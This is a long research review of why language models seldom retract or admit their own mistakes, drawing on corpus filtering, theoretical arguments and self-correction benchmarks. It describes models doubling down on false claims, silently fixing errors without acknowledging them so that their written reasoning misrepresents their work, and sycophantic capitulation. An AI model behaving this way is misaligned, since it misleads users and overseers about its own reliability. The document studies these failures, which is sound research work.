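Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) documented C4, a widely used corpus made by filtering one snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. No published study seems to have counted admissions of error before and after such filtering, so most claims about its effect on them are conjecture.

A little is known about what dataset makers leave out. EurlexResources contains laws but apparently not the notices that correct them. When Gracia checked 3,001 papers in peS2o, only three still had a list of references, so processing had evidently removed the list from nearly all the others. Processing may also remove correction notices, but nobody has shown that it does.

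Filtering could thin out admissions in several ways. A quality filter that favors edited prose would probably discard much of the chatty writing in which people say "oops". Comments make up 86 million of the 181 million words in Lutzky and Kehoe's blog corpus, so software that kept only the main text of each page would discard nearly half the words. Leaving out forums would remove places like r/ChangeMyView, where a concession appears in the same thread as the argument that prompted it.

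Deduplication, which removes repeated or nearly repeated text, could remove corrections too. If a crawl contains a news story both before and after its correction, the two versions will be almost identical, and the software may keep only the earlier one, which lacks the admission. It may also treat stock wording such as "an earlier version of this article misstated" as boilerplate and remove it.

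Some of these steps could have the opposite effect. People often copy a false claim more widely than its correction. Removing duplicates would then delete more copies of the error and leave corrections proportionally more common. A quality filter would also remove many pages that say "Sorry, this page no longer exists", which a search for apologies would otherwise count by mistake.

The net effect is an empirical matter, and a simple ratio would measure it:

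- relative survival = share of admissions that survive the filter ÷ share of all text that survives

If a filter kept 10% of the text but only 4% of the admissions, their relative survival would be 0.4, meaning they would be 40% as common in the filtered text as in the original. A ratio above 1 would mean that filtering made admissions more common. Researchers would need to calculate the ratio separately for each step, because a loss in one could offset a gain in another.

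### A better count

To estimate how often corrections appear, researchers could draw random documents from a web corpus, sampling news, blogs, forums and scientific papers separately, and search them for a broad list of phrases such as "I was wrong", "oops" and "an earlier version". Readers would then judge whether each match in a sample was a real correction. A language model could do most of this judging if people first checked its judgments by hand.

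For each match, the reader would record whether the writer was speaking sincerely about their own mistake, whether the passage identified the mistake, and whether it corrected it. The reader would also note whether the original error was in the same document and whether anyone had objected to it. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) includes instructions for a model that judges reasoning traces, and one of its rules could also be used here. An expression of doubt counts as backtracking only if an attempt to check or correct something follows. Attempts to fix something that wasn't wrong go in a separate category.

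Readers would have to check some documents with no matching phrase to find out how many admissions the search had missed. If *m* of the *N* documents have a match, and a share *p* of those and a share *q* of the rest contain a real admission, then the estimated number of documents with an admission is *mp* + (*N* − *m*)*q*.

Suppose a phrase search matches 10,000 of a million documents, and 20% of the matches are real admissions of error, which gives 2,000. Readers then check 5,000 of the other documents and find five more. At that rate, the 990,000 documents that didn't match would contain about 990 admissions, so the search would have missed about a third of the total. Because this estimate rests on only five cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 2,300. A more precise estimate would require reading many more documents, which may be one reason why nobody has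 made one.

Even a good count of admissions would not show how many errors people could have admitted. Gracia's method avoids this problem by starting with a list of known errors and looking for the correction of each. The same approach would work for retracted papers and newspaper stories with published corrections, and it would show how often a corpus contains the error, the correction, or both in one document. It wouldn't work for errors that nobody corrected, because they don't appear on any list.

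## Theories of how rare corrections could affect a model

An exact count of the corrections in a training corpus would not show how their rarity affects a model. In September 2024 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered an explanation for why chatbots so seldom retract a statement. It depends more on the kind of writer that developers train a chatbot to imitate than on how many corrections the web contains.

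### The ideal expert

The argument starts with what a model learns from predicting other people's text. Nostalgebraist imagines a document in which a Princeton physics professor calls the "Neural Pseudospectral Method" the state of the art in an obscure (and invented) field. A reader who knows nothing about the field can predict that the professor will keep treating this method as the best, and can infer that it probably is. Documents like this appear throughout a model's training data. The model predicts them better if it treats each new statement as information about the world, so it learns to do that everywhere.

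The habit leads to errors when the model writes its own text. Any detail that wasn't already in its weights is invented, but the model continues as though someone better informed had supplied it. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the text the model has to continue. People who name a paper's author have usually looked it up, so the model carries on as if Maxwell were the author.

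According to nostalgebraist, post-training makes this worse. Users once began their prompts by telling a model that it was a highly capable expert, and chat training does the same thing less crudely. Developers want the model's best estimate of the truth, not what some particular person might say, so they train it on good answers until it writes like an ideal expert on whatever the user asks about.

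An ideal expert would know the subject too well to write that the answer is P and then add "whoops, I was wrong". So the more closely a model imitates an expert, the less likely it is to correct itself. The model's own made-up claims also carry more weight, since they now appear to come from a reliable source. Nostalgebraist expects this to happen unless post-training gives a clear signal against it.

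Giving that signal is difficult because annotators, the people who write or rate example answers, would have to find out which questions the model can't answer. They can train an expert with only the right answers, but the model then learns to answer correctly where it has the knowledge and to bluff where it doesn't, not when to say "I don't know". Nostalgebraist doesn't consider this a deep problem, because one could train the expert first, then train it again on its own answers, encouraging caution wherever they were false or changed between attempts.

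The loss-of-confidence survey showed that experts do have mistakes to take back, so the claim that they have none is too strong. The argument still works, though, because a model learns from finished documents, from which experts have already removed most of their mistakes.

### Objections and replies

One commenter asked nostalgebraist whether the post was claiming that good text rarely contains corrections and post-training steers models towards good text, or that people rarely correct themselves when writing as prestigious experts. The commenter saw no reason to believe the second claim. The first is broader and is enough to explain why models rarely correct themselves. It is close to the scarcity hypothesis, but it places the shortage in the kind of text that post-training selects, not in the web as a whole. Even if people on the web often admitted mistakes, a model that had learned to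 write like an encyclopedia would still seldom do so.

Another commenter objected to the example of the physics professor, because outsiders find it hard to tell which method leads a research field and a professor has a motive to praise the method they work on. Nostalgebraist agreed that the example was flawed but thought the point still held. That seems right, because the habit helps in training as long as statements are usually informative.

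The most interesting objection cites o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. In one of its mathematical solutions, o1 began a sentence that needed the degree of some expression, broke off, and wrote that it would compute the degree. A model imitating a confident document would have filled in a number. Nobody posted a reply, but the original argument can answer the objection. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, which could override the habit of imitating confident documents, and Tsui found that reasoning models have little or no self-correction blind spot. Besides, o1 had not yet said anything false, and stopping at that point is easier than taking back a claim.

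### Choices that look like evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) works out the mathematics of a model that wrongly treats its own output as evidence. In its simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. From records that show the expert's choices and winnings but not what the expert knew, a model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always wins.

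Now the model has to choose, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = (1 × ½) ÷ (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model is now certain of winning, though its real chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own choices as interventions, which provide no evidence about where the prize was, so its estimated chance of winning stays at one half.

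A longer example shows how this can lead to doubling down. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of a program that imitates the expert and counts its own choices as evidence. In two of them, it settles on a bad machine. When the program treats its choices as interventions, it ends up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

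Their settings explain why the program still favors a machine after losing on it. An expert's choice of a machine multiplies its odds of being the best, relative to any one rival, by six (0.6 ÷ 0.1), and a failure to pay cuts those odds to a third (0.25 ÷ 0.75). The program treats its own choice as if it were an expert's, so after choosing a machine at random and losing, it rates that machine twice as highly against each rival as it did before.

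This mechanism doesn't depend on admissions of error being scarce. Ortega and colleagues point out that it would persist even if the data contained every possible sequence of choices and results, because what the expert knew would still be missing. More web pages on which people admit mistakes wouldn't supply that knowledge. Douglas and colleagues likewise argue that a larger model and more of the same data wouldn't help. They prove that, in an idealized case, repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions eliminates the delusion, and they show that it improves small models that play simple games.

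Imitation can also fail because examples of some situations are scarce. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* retells a story from Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*. In 2009 Stéphane Ross, then a graduate student, tried to train a neural network to play the racing game SuperTuxKart by copying him. After hours of his play, the network still struggled to stay on the track. An expert driver almost never gets into trouble, so the training data contains almost no examples of recovering from it.

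More examples of recovery should help chatbots if they resemble Ross's driver. If they are more like the slot-machine program, other people's examples won't be enough, and they will need practice on their own mistakes. A model could have both faults.

### What models infer from earlier text

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model's past errors affect what it does next. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. At each turn, a model had to look up one or more words and add their numbers to a running total. The researchers planted errors in the record of the model's earlier answers. They scored only whether the model updated the total correctly, so an earlier wrong total didn't count against it. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100.

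Larger models also showed this effect, but models that reason before answering did not. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) cautions that researchers have established the effect only in tests with planted histories and no outside environment.

These results support the premise that a model draws conclusions from earlier text, but they fit badly with the idea that it imitates an ideal expert. A model imitating someone who is never wrong should have accepted the total and kept adding correctly. These models behaved more as if they had inferred that the writer was bad at arithmetic. Neither inference would lead a model to point out an earlier error.

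In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered hard multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers earlier in the conversation. More than 75% of their wrong choices repeated one of those earlier mistakes. The models also became more confident after seeing earlier answers, even incorrect ones. They repeated the user's mistakes as well as the assistant's, so the cause can't simply be that a model sticks to what it has said.

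### Rare overall, or rare after an error

A correction can be rare in a corpus for two reasons:

- share of documents with a correction = share with a visible error × share of those in which the writer corrects it

Once an error is on the page, the second factor is what matters for predicting the next words. Suppose that 500 documents in a million contain a visible error and that their writers correct half of them. The corpus then has only 250 corrections, or one per 4,000 documents, but a model could learn that a correction follows an error half the time. If 100,000 documents contained an error and writers corrected 1%, there would be 1,000 corrections, four times as many, and the model would learn to let errors stand. (These figures are invented, as are the others in this part.)

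The style of the writing matters too. Suppose 10,000 documents each contain a visible error, and writers correct 1% of the errors in polished documents and 20% of those in informal ones.

| Polished share | Corrections in polished documents | Corrections in informal documents | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 of 9,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 2.9% |
| 99% | 99 of 9,900 | 20 of 100 | about 1.2% |

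The overall correction rate falls by more than half, though no writer has become less willing to admit a mistake. Filtering out most forums and blog comments could have this effect. But a model can distinguish a forum from an encyclopedia, so it could still learn the two rates separately if 20 informal corrections are enough. Post-training might then matter more than the filter, because a model that writes only in the polished style would correct 1% of its errors whichever mixture it was trained on. This example is a numerical version of nostalgebraist's argument.

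Models may not learn such rates accurately. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) discuss the theory in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Next-token prediction needn't make errors worse as a text gets longer if the model has enough data and can represent the process that produced its training text. If it can't represent that process, errors can grow with length. Real models probably can't represent all of human writing exactly, so the first case is an idealization.

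Even that guarantee covers only the distribution of text as a whole, so a model could still fail badly in rare situations. If one document in 10,000 contained a visible error, a model could mishandle every one of them and still predict the other 99.99% perfectly. So a shortage of visible errors, which is what went wrong with Ross's driver, could do more harm than a shortage of corrections.

Researchers have disagreed about whether errors accumulate as a language model generates text. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) gave a model shuffled or random words to continue, and the model still wrote text of reasonable quality. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured the accumulation of errors and concluded that it does occur. Neither result settles how rare corrections affect a model's willingness to concede mistakes, because a model can return to fluent prose after a garbled passage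 without mentioning that anything was wrong.

A model could also match the human rate of corrections exactly and still concede too little, because it makes more mistakes than the people it learned from. Suppose writers get 2% of their claims wrong and retract half of those, so they retract 1% of all their claims. A model that gets 20% of its claims wrong, and can't detect which ones, would match that rate by retracting 1% of its claims at random. It would then retract only 1% of its wrong claims, compared with 50% for the writers.

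### Unable to correct, or slow to start

If training text contains few corrections, a model might not learn how to find and fix errors. Alternatively, it might learn how but seldom do it, because the words that begin a correction are unlikely to follow a confident statement.

| Test | If the model can't correct | If it can but rarely starts |
|---|---|---|
| A user presents the same error | It still fails | It corrects the error |
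| Someone adds "Wait" after its answer | Little improvement | Many more corrections |
| Developers train it on a few thousand corrections | Gains mainly in the subjects they cover | Gains in other subjects too |

Studies by Tsui and by Yang and Jia both found that models left errors uncorrected even though they knew enough to correct them, so at least some failures happen because the model doesn't start a correction. Neither study shows what share of all errors this explains, since both chose or constructed errors that the models should have been able to recognize.

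A model that starts to correct a mistake may still fail to fix it. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that models trained on artificial errors often repeated the original mistake even after catching it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a wrong first attempt pulls later reasoning towards the same error even when the model recognizes that the attempt was wrong.

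Correction rates are also hard to compare across models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. It attributes this to stronger models making fewer easy mistakes, so that their remaining errors are harder to fix. If so, a low correction rate in a strong model needn't mean that it is reluctant to correct itself.

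If a model can correct itself but rarely starts, scarcity is only one possible reason. Several other explanations predict the same silence.

### Rival explanations

Raters may prefer answers that sound confident, or answers that agree with them. Preference training would then teach models to double down in the first case and capitulate in the second. It could therefore explain both behaviors, while the scarcity hypothesis has trouble explaining capitulation. The preference explanation also predicts that the behavior should change when preference training begins, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that most sycophancy was already present before that stage. The two explanations overlap if raters' tastes also make corrections scarce in post-training data, as Tsui suggests.

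Yang and Jia propose that a model keeps a wrong answer because its internal state at that moment represents the answer as true. This may happen even if the model would give the contradicting facts when asked separately. In that case nothing is holding back a correction, because the model hasn't registered an error. This fits the last step of nostalgebraist's argument, that a statement gains credibility because it is already in the text.

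The scarcity hypothesis and the momentary-belief account make different predictions about a model that represents its own answer as false. The scarcity hypothesis predicts that the model will often not retract it, having seen too few corrections, while the belief account predicts that it usually will. If the belief account is right, more examples of people conceding would help only if they also made the model's internal judgments more accurate. The two could still be parts of one process, since training on uncorrected claims might lead a model to represent written claims as true.

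### The spectral theory

A third rival theory is that generating text suppresses error detection. Petrova and Vejsiu published this theory in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (July 2026). They treat a mistake as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model continues writing.

Let *h*ₜ be the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at token *t*. The matrix *J*ₜ = ∂*h*ₜ/∂*h*ₜ₋₁ describes how a small change in the state at one token alters the state at the next. The product of these matrices over *T* tokens, *F*, describes how a small change develops over the whole passage. The spectral radius of *F*, ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It is roughly the factor by which a small change grows in the long run each time *F* is applied.

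The central claim is that a model has a self-correction blind spot if and only if ρ ≥ 1. When ρ is below 1, the disturbance dies away and the model can revise its mistake. The theory makes four assumptions:

- The matrices *J*ₜ are bounded in size.
- Each state is the previous state plus a differentiable update, *h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, earlier tokens).
- The largest eigenvalue of *F* isn't a repeated one.
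- Each update in reinforcement learning has a bounded size. (Only the theory's result about training needs this.)

The assumption about how states are updated doesn't hold for a standard transformer, the design behind most large language models. A transformer passes the running sum from layer to layer at a single token's position, and information from earlier tokens arrives through a separate mechanism called attention.

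The proof also does not adequately justify the step from a growing disturbance to an undetected error, since a disturbance might become easier to notice as it grows. If the disturbance fades, that might mean the model has lost information about its error, not that it can fix it.

Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a model corrects users' errors more easily than its own because users' errors enter the model as fixed tokens. But a model's own words also become fixed tokens as soon as it has written them. And in the main experiment that the theory sets out to explain, the models hadn't generated the errors. Tsui had placed them in the assistant's turn, so the act of generating the errors can't have caused the blind spot.

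The theory also gives a condition for a correction marker such as "Wait" to work. The marker's sensitivity, the relative size of the change it makes to the internal state, must exceed (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). However, the algebra in the proof yields a sensitivity below this value, and the proof then reverses the inequality with a verbal argument.

The condition also doesn't apply where it is needed. The theory places the blind spot at ρ of 1 or more, where the threshold is zero or negative, and Petrova and Vejsiu call it vacuous. They say that training must reduce ρ first, yet "Wait" helped models that had the blind spot without any further training. To reproduce that result, they use ρ = 0.95, a value at which there is no blind spot to remove under their theory.

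Petrova and Vejsiu appear to report the only tests so far. They estimated ρ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary text models, which had blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%. For two reasoning models, the estimates were 0.81 and 0.74, and the blind spots were 9.8% and 7.4%. This fits the prediction, but any other effect of reasoning training could explain the difference equally well. The figures are also inconsistent, since the main results give an average blind spot of 64.5% across the four models before any intervention, while the four separate figures average about 36%. A better test would be to vary ρ within a single model and check whether its blind spot appears or disappears as ρ crosses 1.

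## Tests of whether models correct themselves unprompted

Self-Correction Bench, a test by the independent researcher Tsui, revealed the blind spot that Petrova and Vejsiu tried to explain. It puts the same mistake in either a user's message or the model's own answer and measures how often the model goes on to give the right answer.

### The same error in two places

One item pairs a request for the sum of 1 and 1 with the wrong answer, 3. In the external version, the user's message contains both the question and the sentence "The answer is 3." In the internal version, the user's message contains only the question, and the model's reply begins with the wrong sentence, as though the model had written it. Tsui leaves out the marker that would end the reply, so the model can continue. Neither version includes an instruction to check anything. In the printed example, the model corrects the answer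 to 2 in the external version but adds nothing after the wrong answer in the internal version.

The self-correction blind spot compares the two success rates:

- blind spot = 1 − (share of errors corrected in the model's answer ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2% of the errors in users' messages but only 1.9% of the same errors in its own answers, which gives a blind spot of 97%. The blind spot is the relative drop from the first rate to the second, so a model that corrects both equally poorly has a blind spot of zero. Llama-3.3-70B had a blind spot of only about 31% on the hardest dataset, partly because it corrected 36% of the errors in users' messages.

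The first of three datasets, SCLI5, has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school-level word problems, each with a faulty solution that GPT-4.1 wrote on request. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems, with wrong solutions that a version of GPT-4 produced in earlier research. The table averages results from 14 open-weight models, none in a reasoning mode.

| Dataset | Error in user's message | Error in model's answer | Error in model's answer, then "Wait" |
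|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%, with large differences between models. Llama 4 Maverick corrected 61% of the errors in its own answers, averaged over the three datasets, and Mistral Small corrected 2%. Closed models also had blind spots, with Claude Sonnet 4's ranging from 33% to 57%.

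These scores count a reply as a success if its final answer is right, even if it never mentions the error. The blind spot therefore measures whether models repair errors, not whether they admit them.

### Adding "Wait"

The last column of the table shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error and let the model continue. The average blind spot fell by 89.3% without further training. That figure measures the reduction in the gap between the two conditions, not the share of errors the models fixed. Even with "Wait", they failed on half of the problems in PRM800K-SC. "But" and "However" helped less, raising the success rate on GSM8K-SC to about 61% and 60%, compared with 80% for "Wait".

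The single word "Wait" can't teach a model arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors. This suggests that they failed to begin correcting, not that they lacked the ability. However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. In the study of confidence and critique described earlier, a prompt that urged Llama3-8B-Instruct to look for errors did make it abandon right answers.

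Some of the improvement may also come from keeping the model writing. Several models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral Small, often produced an empty continuation, which counts as a failure. Any added word would have prevented them from stopping there. "Wait" did better than "But" and "However", so its meaning probably also matters. A comparison with a neutral word would separate the two effects.

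Tsui also shifted the models' internal activations along a "conversational-role direction", a pattern that distinguishes text in the user's turn from text in the model's. On GSM8K-SC, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate at correcting errors in its own answers from 1.9% to 25.8%, and a stronger shift raised it to 31.4%. Random shifts of the same size had almost no effect, and shifting the activations the opposite way reduced the rate to about zero. The direction calculated from GSM8K-SC also worked on the other two datasets. Whose turn an error is in therefore affects whether the model corrects it. But the shifts closed only about half of Llama's gap on GSM8K-SC, so something else must contribute.

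### Planted errors and real ones

The 64.5% is not an estimate of how often chatbots overlook their mistakes in everyday use, because Tsui cautions that planted errors may not resemble the ones models naturally make. A further test suggests that the difference between planted and natural errors is large. Each of three small models was shown its own errors in mathematics and factual questions, as if a user had written them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors.

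Two of these models had corrected 65% and 90% of the planted errors in users' messages on GSM8K-SC. The rates most likely differ because a model makes most of its own errors on questions it can't answer, while an experimenter can plant an error in a problem the model could easily solve. Many of the mathematics problems were also very hard, although leaving out two of the hardest collections raised the rates only to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

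Even if the models corrected their own errors as often as they correct a user's, they would still leave about nine in ten of these errors uncorrected. At least for small models, the blind spot may account for only a small share of the mistakes people encounter.

### Errors the model should recognize

Yang and Jia tested models on errors that the models had made themselves and had the knowledge to correct. They asked three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to name a politician born in a given city or a child of a given celebrity's parent, and collected the wrong answers. They then asked separate verification questions, such as where Hillary Clinton was born, and kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it. Finally, they put each remaining answer back into the model's turn and let the model continue.

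On the questions about birthplaces and professions, Llama3.1-8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers, Olmo2-7B 13% and Qwen2.5-7B 11%. On the questions about celebrities' children, the rates were 15% for Llama3.1-8B, 1.5% for Olmo2-7B and 3% for Qwen2.5-7B.

To find out why the models so often failed to retract wrong answers, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations. They trained it to distinguish right from wrong answers to 2,400 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the models' own answers. The probe was poor at predicting whether those answers were right, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract them. This supports their momentary-belief account, in which a model does not retract an answer that it internally represents as true.

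Yang and Jia showed that this belief affects behavior by steering the models' activations at the last token of the answer, leaving the rest of the reply alone. When steered towards treating the answer as false, the models retracted more than 70% of all their answers, right and wrong. Steering the other way almost eliminated retractions. A more selective version, which used a separate probe to decide which answers to steer, raised Llama3.1-8B's recall from 26% to 74%, with 81% precision.

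This result favors the momentary-belief account over the simplest form of the scarcity hypothesis. But Yang and Jia chose the strength of the push by searching for settings that worked, and ordinary doubt may be weaker than that push.

Whether a model stops right after answering can also affect how often it corrects itself. On the birthplace questions, Llama3.1-8B ended its sentence or its reply immediately after 74% of its answers. Forcing it to continue by adding the word "is" after the answer raised its recall from 26% to 57%. On the celebrity questions, adding "is" made almost no difference, so giving a model the chance to correct an error may not be enough.

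### Changing who said it

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's response to an error depends on the label attached to it. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the block where an AI agent writes its reasoning. In all but the baseline condition, they then repeated the claim verbatim as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. Every condition ended with the same instruction to audit the reasoning and name any wrong result, so this experiment measures prompted self-correction.

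Chen and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks in each. In 10 of the 12, at least one label attributing the error to a source outside the model's own reasoning significantly increased how often the model explicitly identified it, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B never identified the error in its own reasoning but identified 87% of the errors labeled as memory. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53% to 93%.

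Repeating the claim might have helped just by drawing the model's attention to it. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the reasoning block, and Qwen2.5-72B's rate rose only from 17% to 23%, compared with 70% for the memory label. Putting plain brackets around the claim gave a rate of 33%. When they replaced the word "memory" with a nonsense tag but kept the message in the system role, the rate was 30%. Much of the memory effect therefore depends on the word "memory" rather than the role. The role still has some effect, because a plain user message raised Qwen's rate to 43%.

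The labels made much less difference to the final answers. In the baseline condition, Qwen answered 77% of the arithmetic tasks correctly and Llama 70%, although they identified the error in only 17% and 0%, respectively. With the memory label, Qwen's accuracy was 80% and Llama's was 57%, but neither change was statistically significant. The models could often work around a false claim without acknowledging that it was false. This matters for studying concessions because a test that scores only final answers would have found almost no problem.

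Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which the models had already let the error pass, so their rates don't show how common this failure is. Their title also overstates the finding a little, since the models did fail to reject claims in their own reasoning, even though they could reject the same claims under another label.

### Recovery from altered reasoning

Silver, Sun and colleagues reported more optimistic results in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (June 2025), which appeared a few weeks before the benchmark. They had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then altered a number, an operator or a phrase, and the original model continued from the altered text. Ordinary models recovered often enough for the researchers to conclude that self-correction is more common than people had thought.

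Two ordinary models appear in both studies, and their results don't differ as much as the conclusions do.

| Model | School problems, Tsui | School problems, Silver and colleagues | Harder problems, Tsui | Harder problems, Silver and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.5% | 43.1% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 58.0% | 41.8% | 15.4% | 54.0% |

On the school problems, each study reports the higher figure for one of the models. The disagreement comes partly from comparing the figures with different things. Tsui compares them with how often models correct the same errors in a user's message, so 27.5% looks low. Silver and colleagues compare theirs with earlier research in which models that reviewed their own work often made it worse, so 43% looks high. Their three smallest models recovered on only 9% to 12% of the school problems, which gives little reason for optimism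 about ordinary models in general.

The gap on harder problems probably reflects the kind of error in each dataset. Each problem in PRM800K-SC is one that a version of GPT-4 got wrong, and the faulty reasoning is the kind a model really produces. Silver and colleagues did not choose problems by how difficult they were for a model, and many of their alterations contradict the question. In one example, a carton holds 15 servings of ice cream in the question but 20 in the altered solution. Nemo 12B continued by dividing by 15 without comment, which only required copying the right number from the question. The researchers acknowledge that such errors may be unrealistically easy to repair.

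Their altered solutions also usually break off partway, so the model has to continue. The wrong answers in SCLI5 are complete sentences, so a model can stop after them.

Small changes in design can produce much larger differences than these. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in solutions that Gemma-2-9B had got right, made the model continue from there, and classified what it did.

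| Task | Right answer, error ignored | Error openly corrected | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

In Jia and Mu's tests on school mathematics problems, Gemma-2-9B recovered 96% of the time. In Silver and colleagues' tests on the same collection of problems, the larger Gemma 2 27B recovered only 12% of the time. Jia and Mu's use of only problems the model had solved explains little of this gap, since Gemma 2 27B solved 91% of the unaltered problems. A likelier reason is that the studies altered the solutions differently. Silver and colleagues asked for changes that would lead to a wrong answer if followed, and their sample prompt includes a recalculated result with the changed phrase. Changing only one number leaves more of the correct solution intact.

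Jia and Mu attribute most of the variation in their results to how hard the task is for the model. A model can ignore a false step in an easy problem but tends to follow one when the problem is hard. This could explain some of the disagreement between studies, but not all of it, because most of the models that Silver and colleagues tested recovered more often on harder problems.

It is also hard to tell how often models ignore an error and how often they openly correct it. Jia and Mu used a language model to classify the replies, and the share of recoveries it labeled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions. Human readers concluded that, with the main instructions, it had counted too many open corrections. The share of wrong answers was stable, so these tests give better evidence about whether models repair errors than about whether they admit them.

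### Reasoning models

Models correct errors far more often when they are trained to reason at length before answering. Tsui found that Qwen3-14B corrected 12% of the errors in its own answers in its ordinary mode and 84% in its thinking mode. Adding "Wait" raised the ordinary mode's rate to 88%. In tests by Silver and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1, also a reasoning model, recovered from errors about 90% of the time on both school problems and harder ones.

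The reasoning model QwQ recovered on 66% of the school problems when it continued from its own altered opening, but on only 24% when it continued from one written by another model. It often failed to start its usual checking after text in an unfamiliar style. R1 didn't have this problem.

Models sometimes correct an error without openly admitting it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic error into the reasoning of four models. Three were smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. On school problems, these three ended their reasoning with a wrong conclusion but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected it in 43% of the school problems and 82% of the harder ones.

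Phan and colleagues call the silent recoveries "hidden" self-correction. They found a direction in the models' activations that distinguished these cases from ordinary right answers. In the largest of the three DeepSeek models, the word most strongly associated with this direction was "Wait", which the model hadn't written. That suggests the model has an internal signal of an error that it doesn't put into words, and the reader still sees a chain of reasoning with the wrong conclusion.

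The models rarely recovered when nobody had planted an error. R1-8B's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of the school problems. In about one in nine of those cases, or 1.9% of all the school problems, its final answer was still right. The other models corrected a smaller share of their errors. This count leaves out mistakes that the models fixed before finishing their reasoning, but it is another sign that planted errors are easier to correct than real ones.

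The newer experiments all indicate that reasoning models have less to gain from outside help. In a small check by Chen and colleagues, R1 identified every planted error under every label, while Qwen3-30B, with reasoning on, still improved from 53% to 83% with the memory label. Jia and Mu found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output followed false steps less often than ordinary models. All the reasoning models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading laboratories have since released much stronger ones.

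### What a finished model can't reveal

Models leave many planted errors alone because they never start a correction, but that doesn't explain most of the real errors they leave uncorrected. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, from November 2026, tested four ordinary open models and concluded that their main weakness was monitoring their reasoning as they wrote it. Yet even when the error was located for them, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems. When Yang and Jia made Llama3.1-8B doubt its intermediate mistakes in school mathematics, it reached the right answer in only 20% of cases.

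We can't tell from either kind of failure what in the training caused it. Tsui attributes the blind spot to a shortage of correction markers in ordinary post-training data and argues that models produce these markers in proportion to their frequency there. But on GSM8K-SC, the same models used markers 180% more often when the error was in a user's message than when it was in their own output. Their training data was the same in both cases, so an overall shortage can't explain the difference. The explanation has to be narrower, such as post-training data containing many examples of assistants correcting users and few of assistants correcting themselves. The marker counts don't distinguish between these two kinds of correction.

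Qwen3-14B, trained on one set of data, corrects 12% of errors with thinking off and 84% with thinking on. It may have learned from different examples in each mode, or thinking may give it more room to check for errors. Testing the finished model can't distinguish between these explanations.

The test also can't show whether models' blind spot for their own errors comes from pretraining or post-training. Web pages aren't divided into user and assistant turns, so models must learn much of what those labels mean in post-training. That makes post-training a plausible cause of any effect that depends on the labels, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it rewards models far more for responding to outside messages than for examining their own reasoning. But a defender of the scarcity hypothesis could reply that the same blind spot would appear if models first learned from the web that people correct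 others more readily than themselves, and post-training only taught them which turn is their own.

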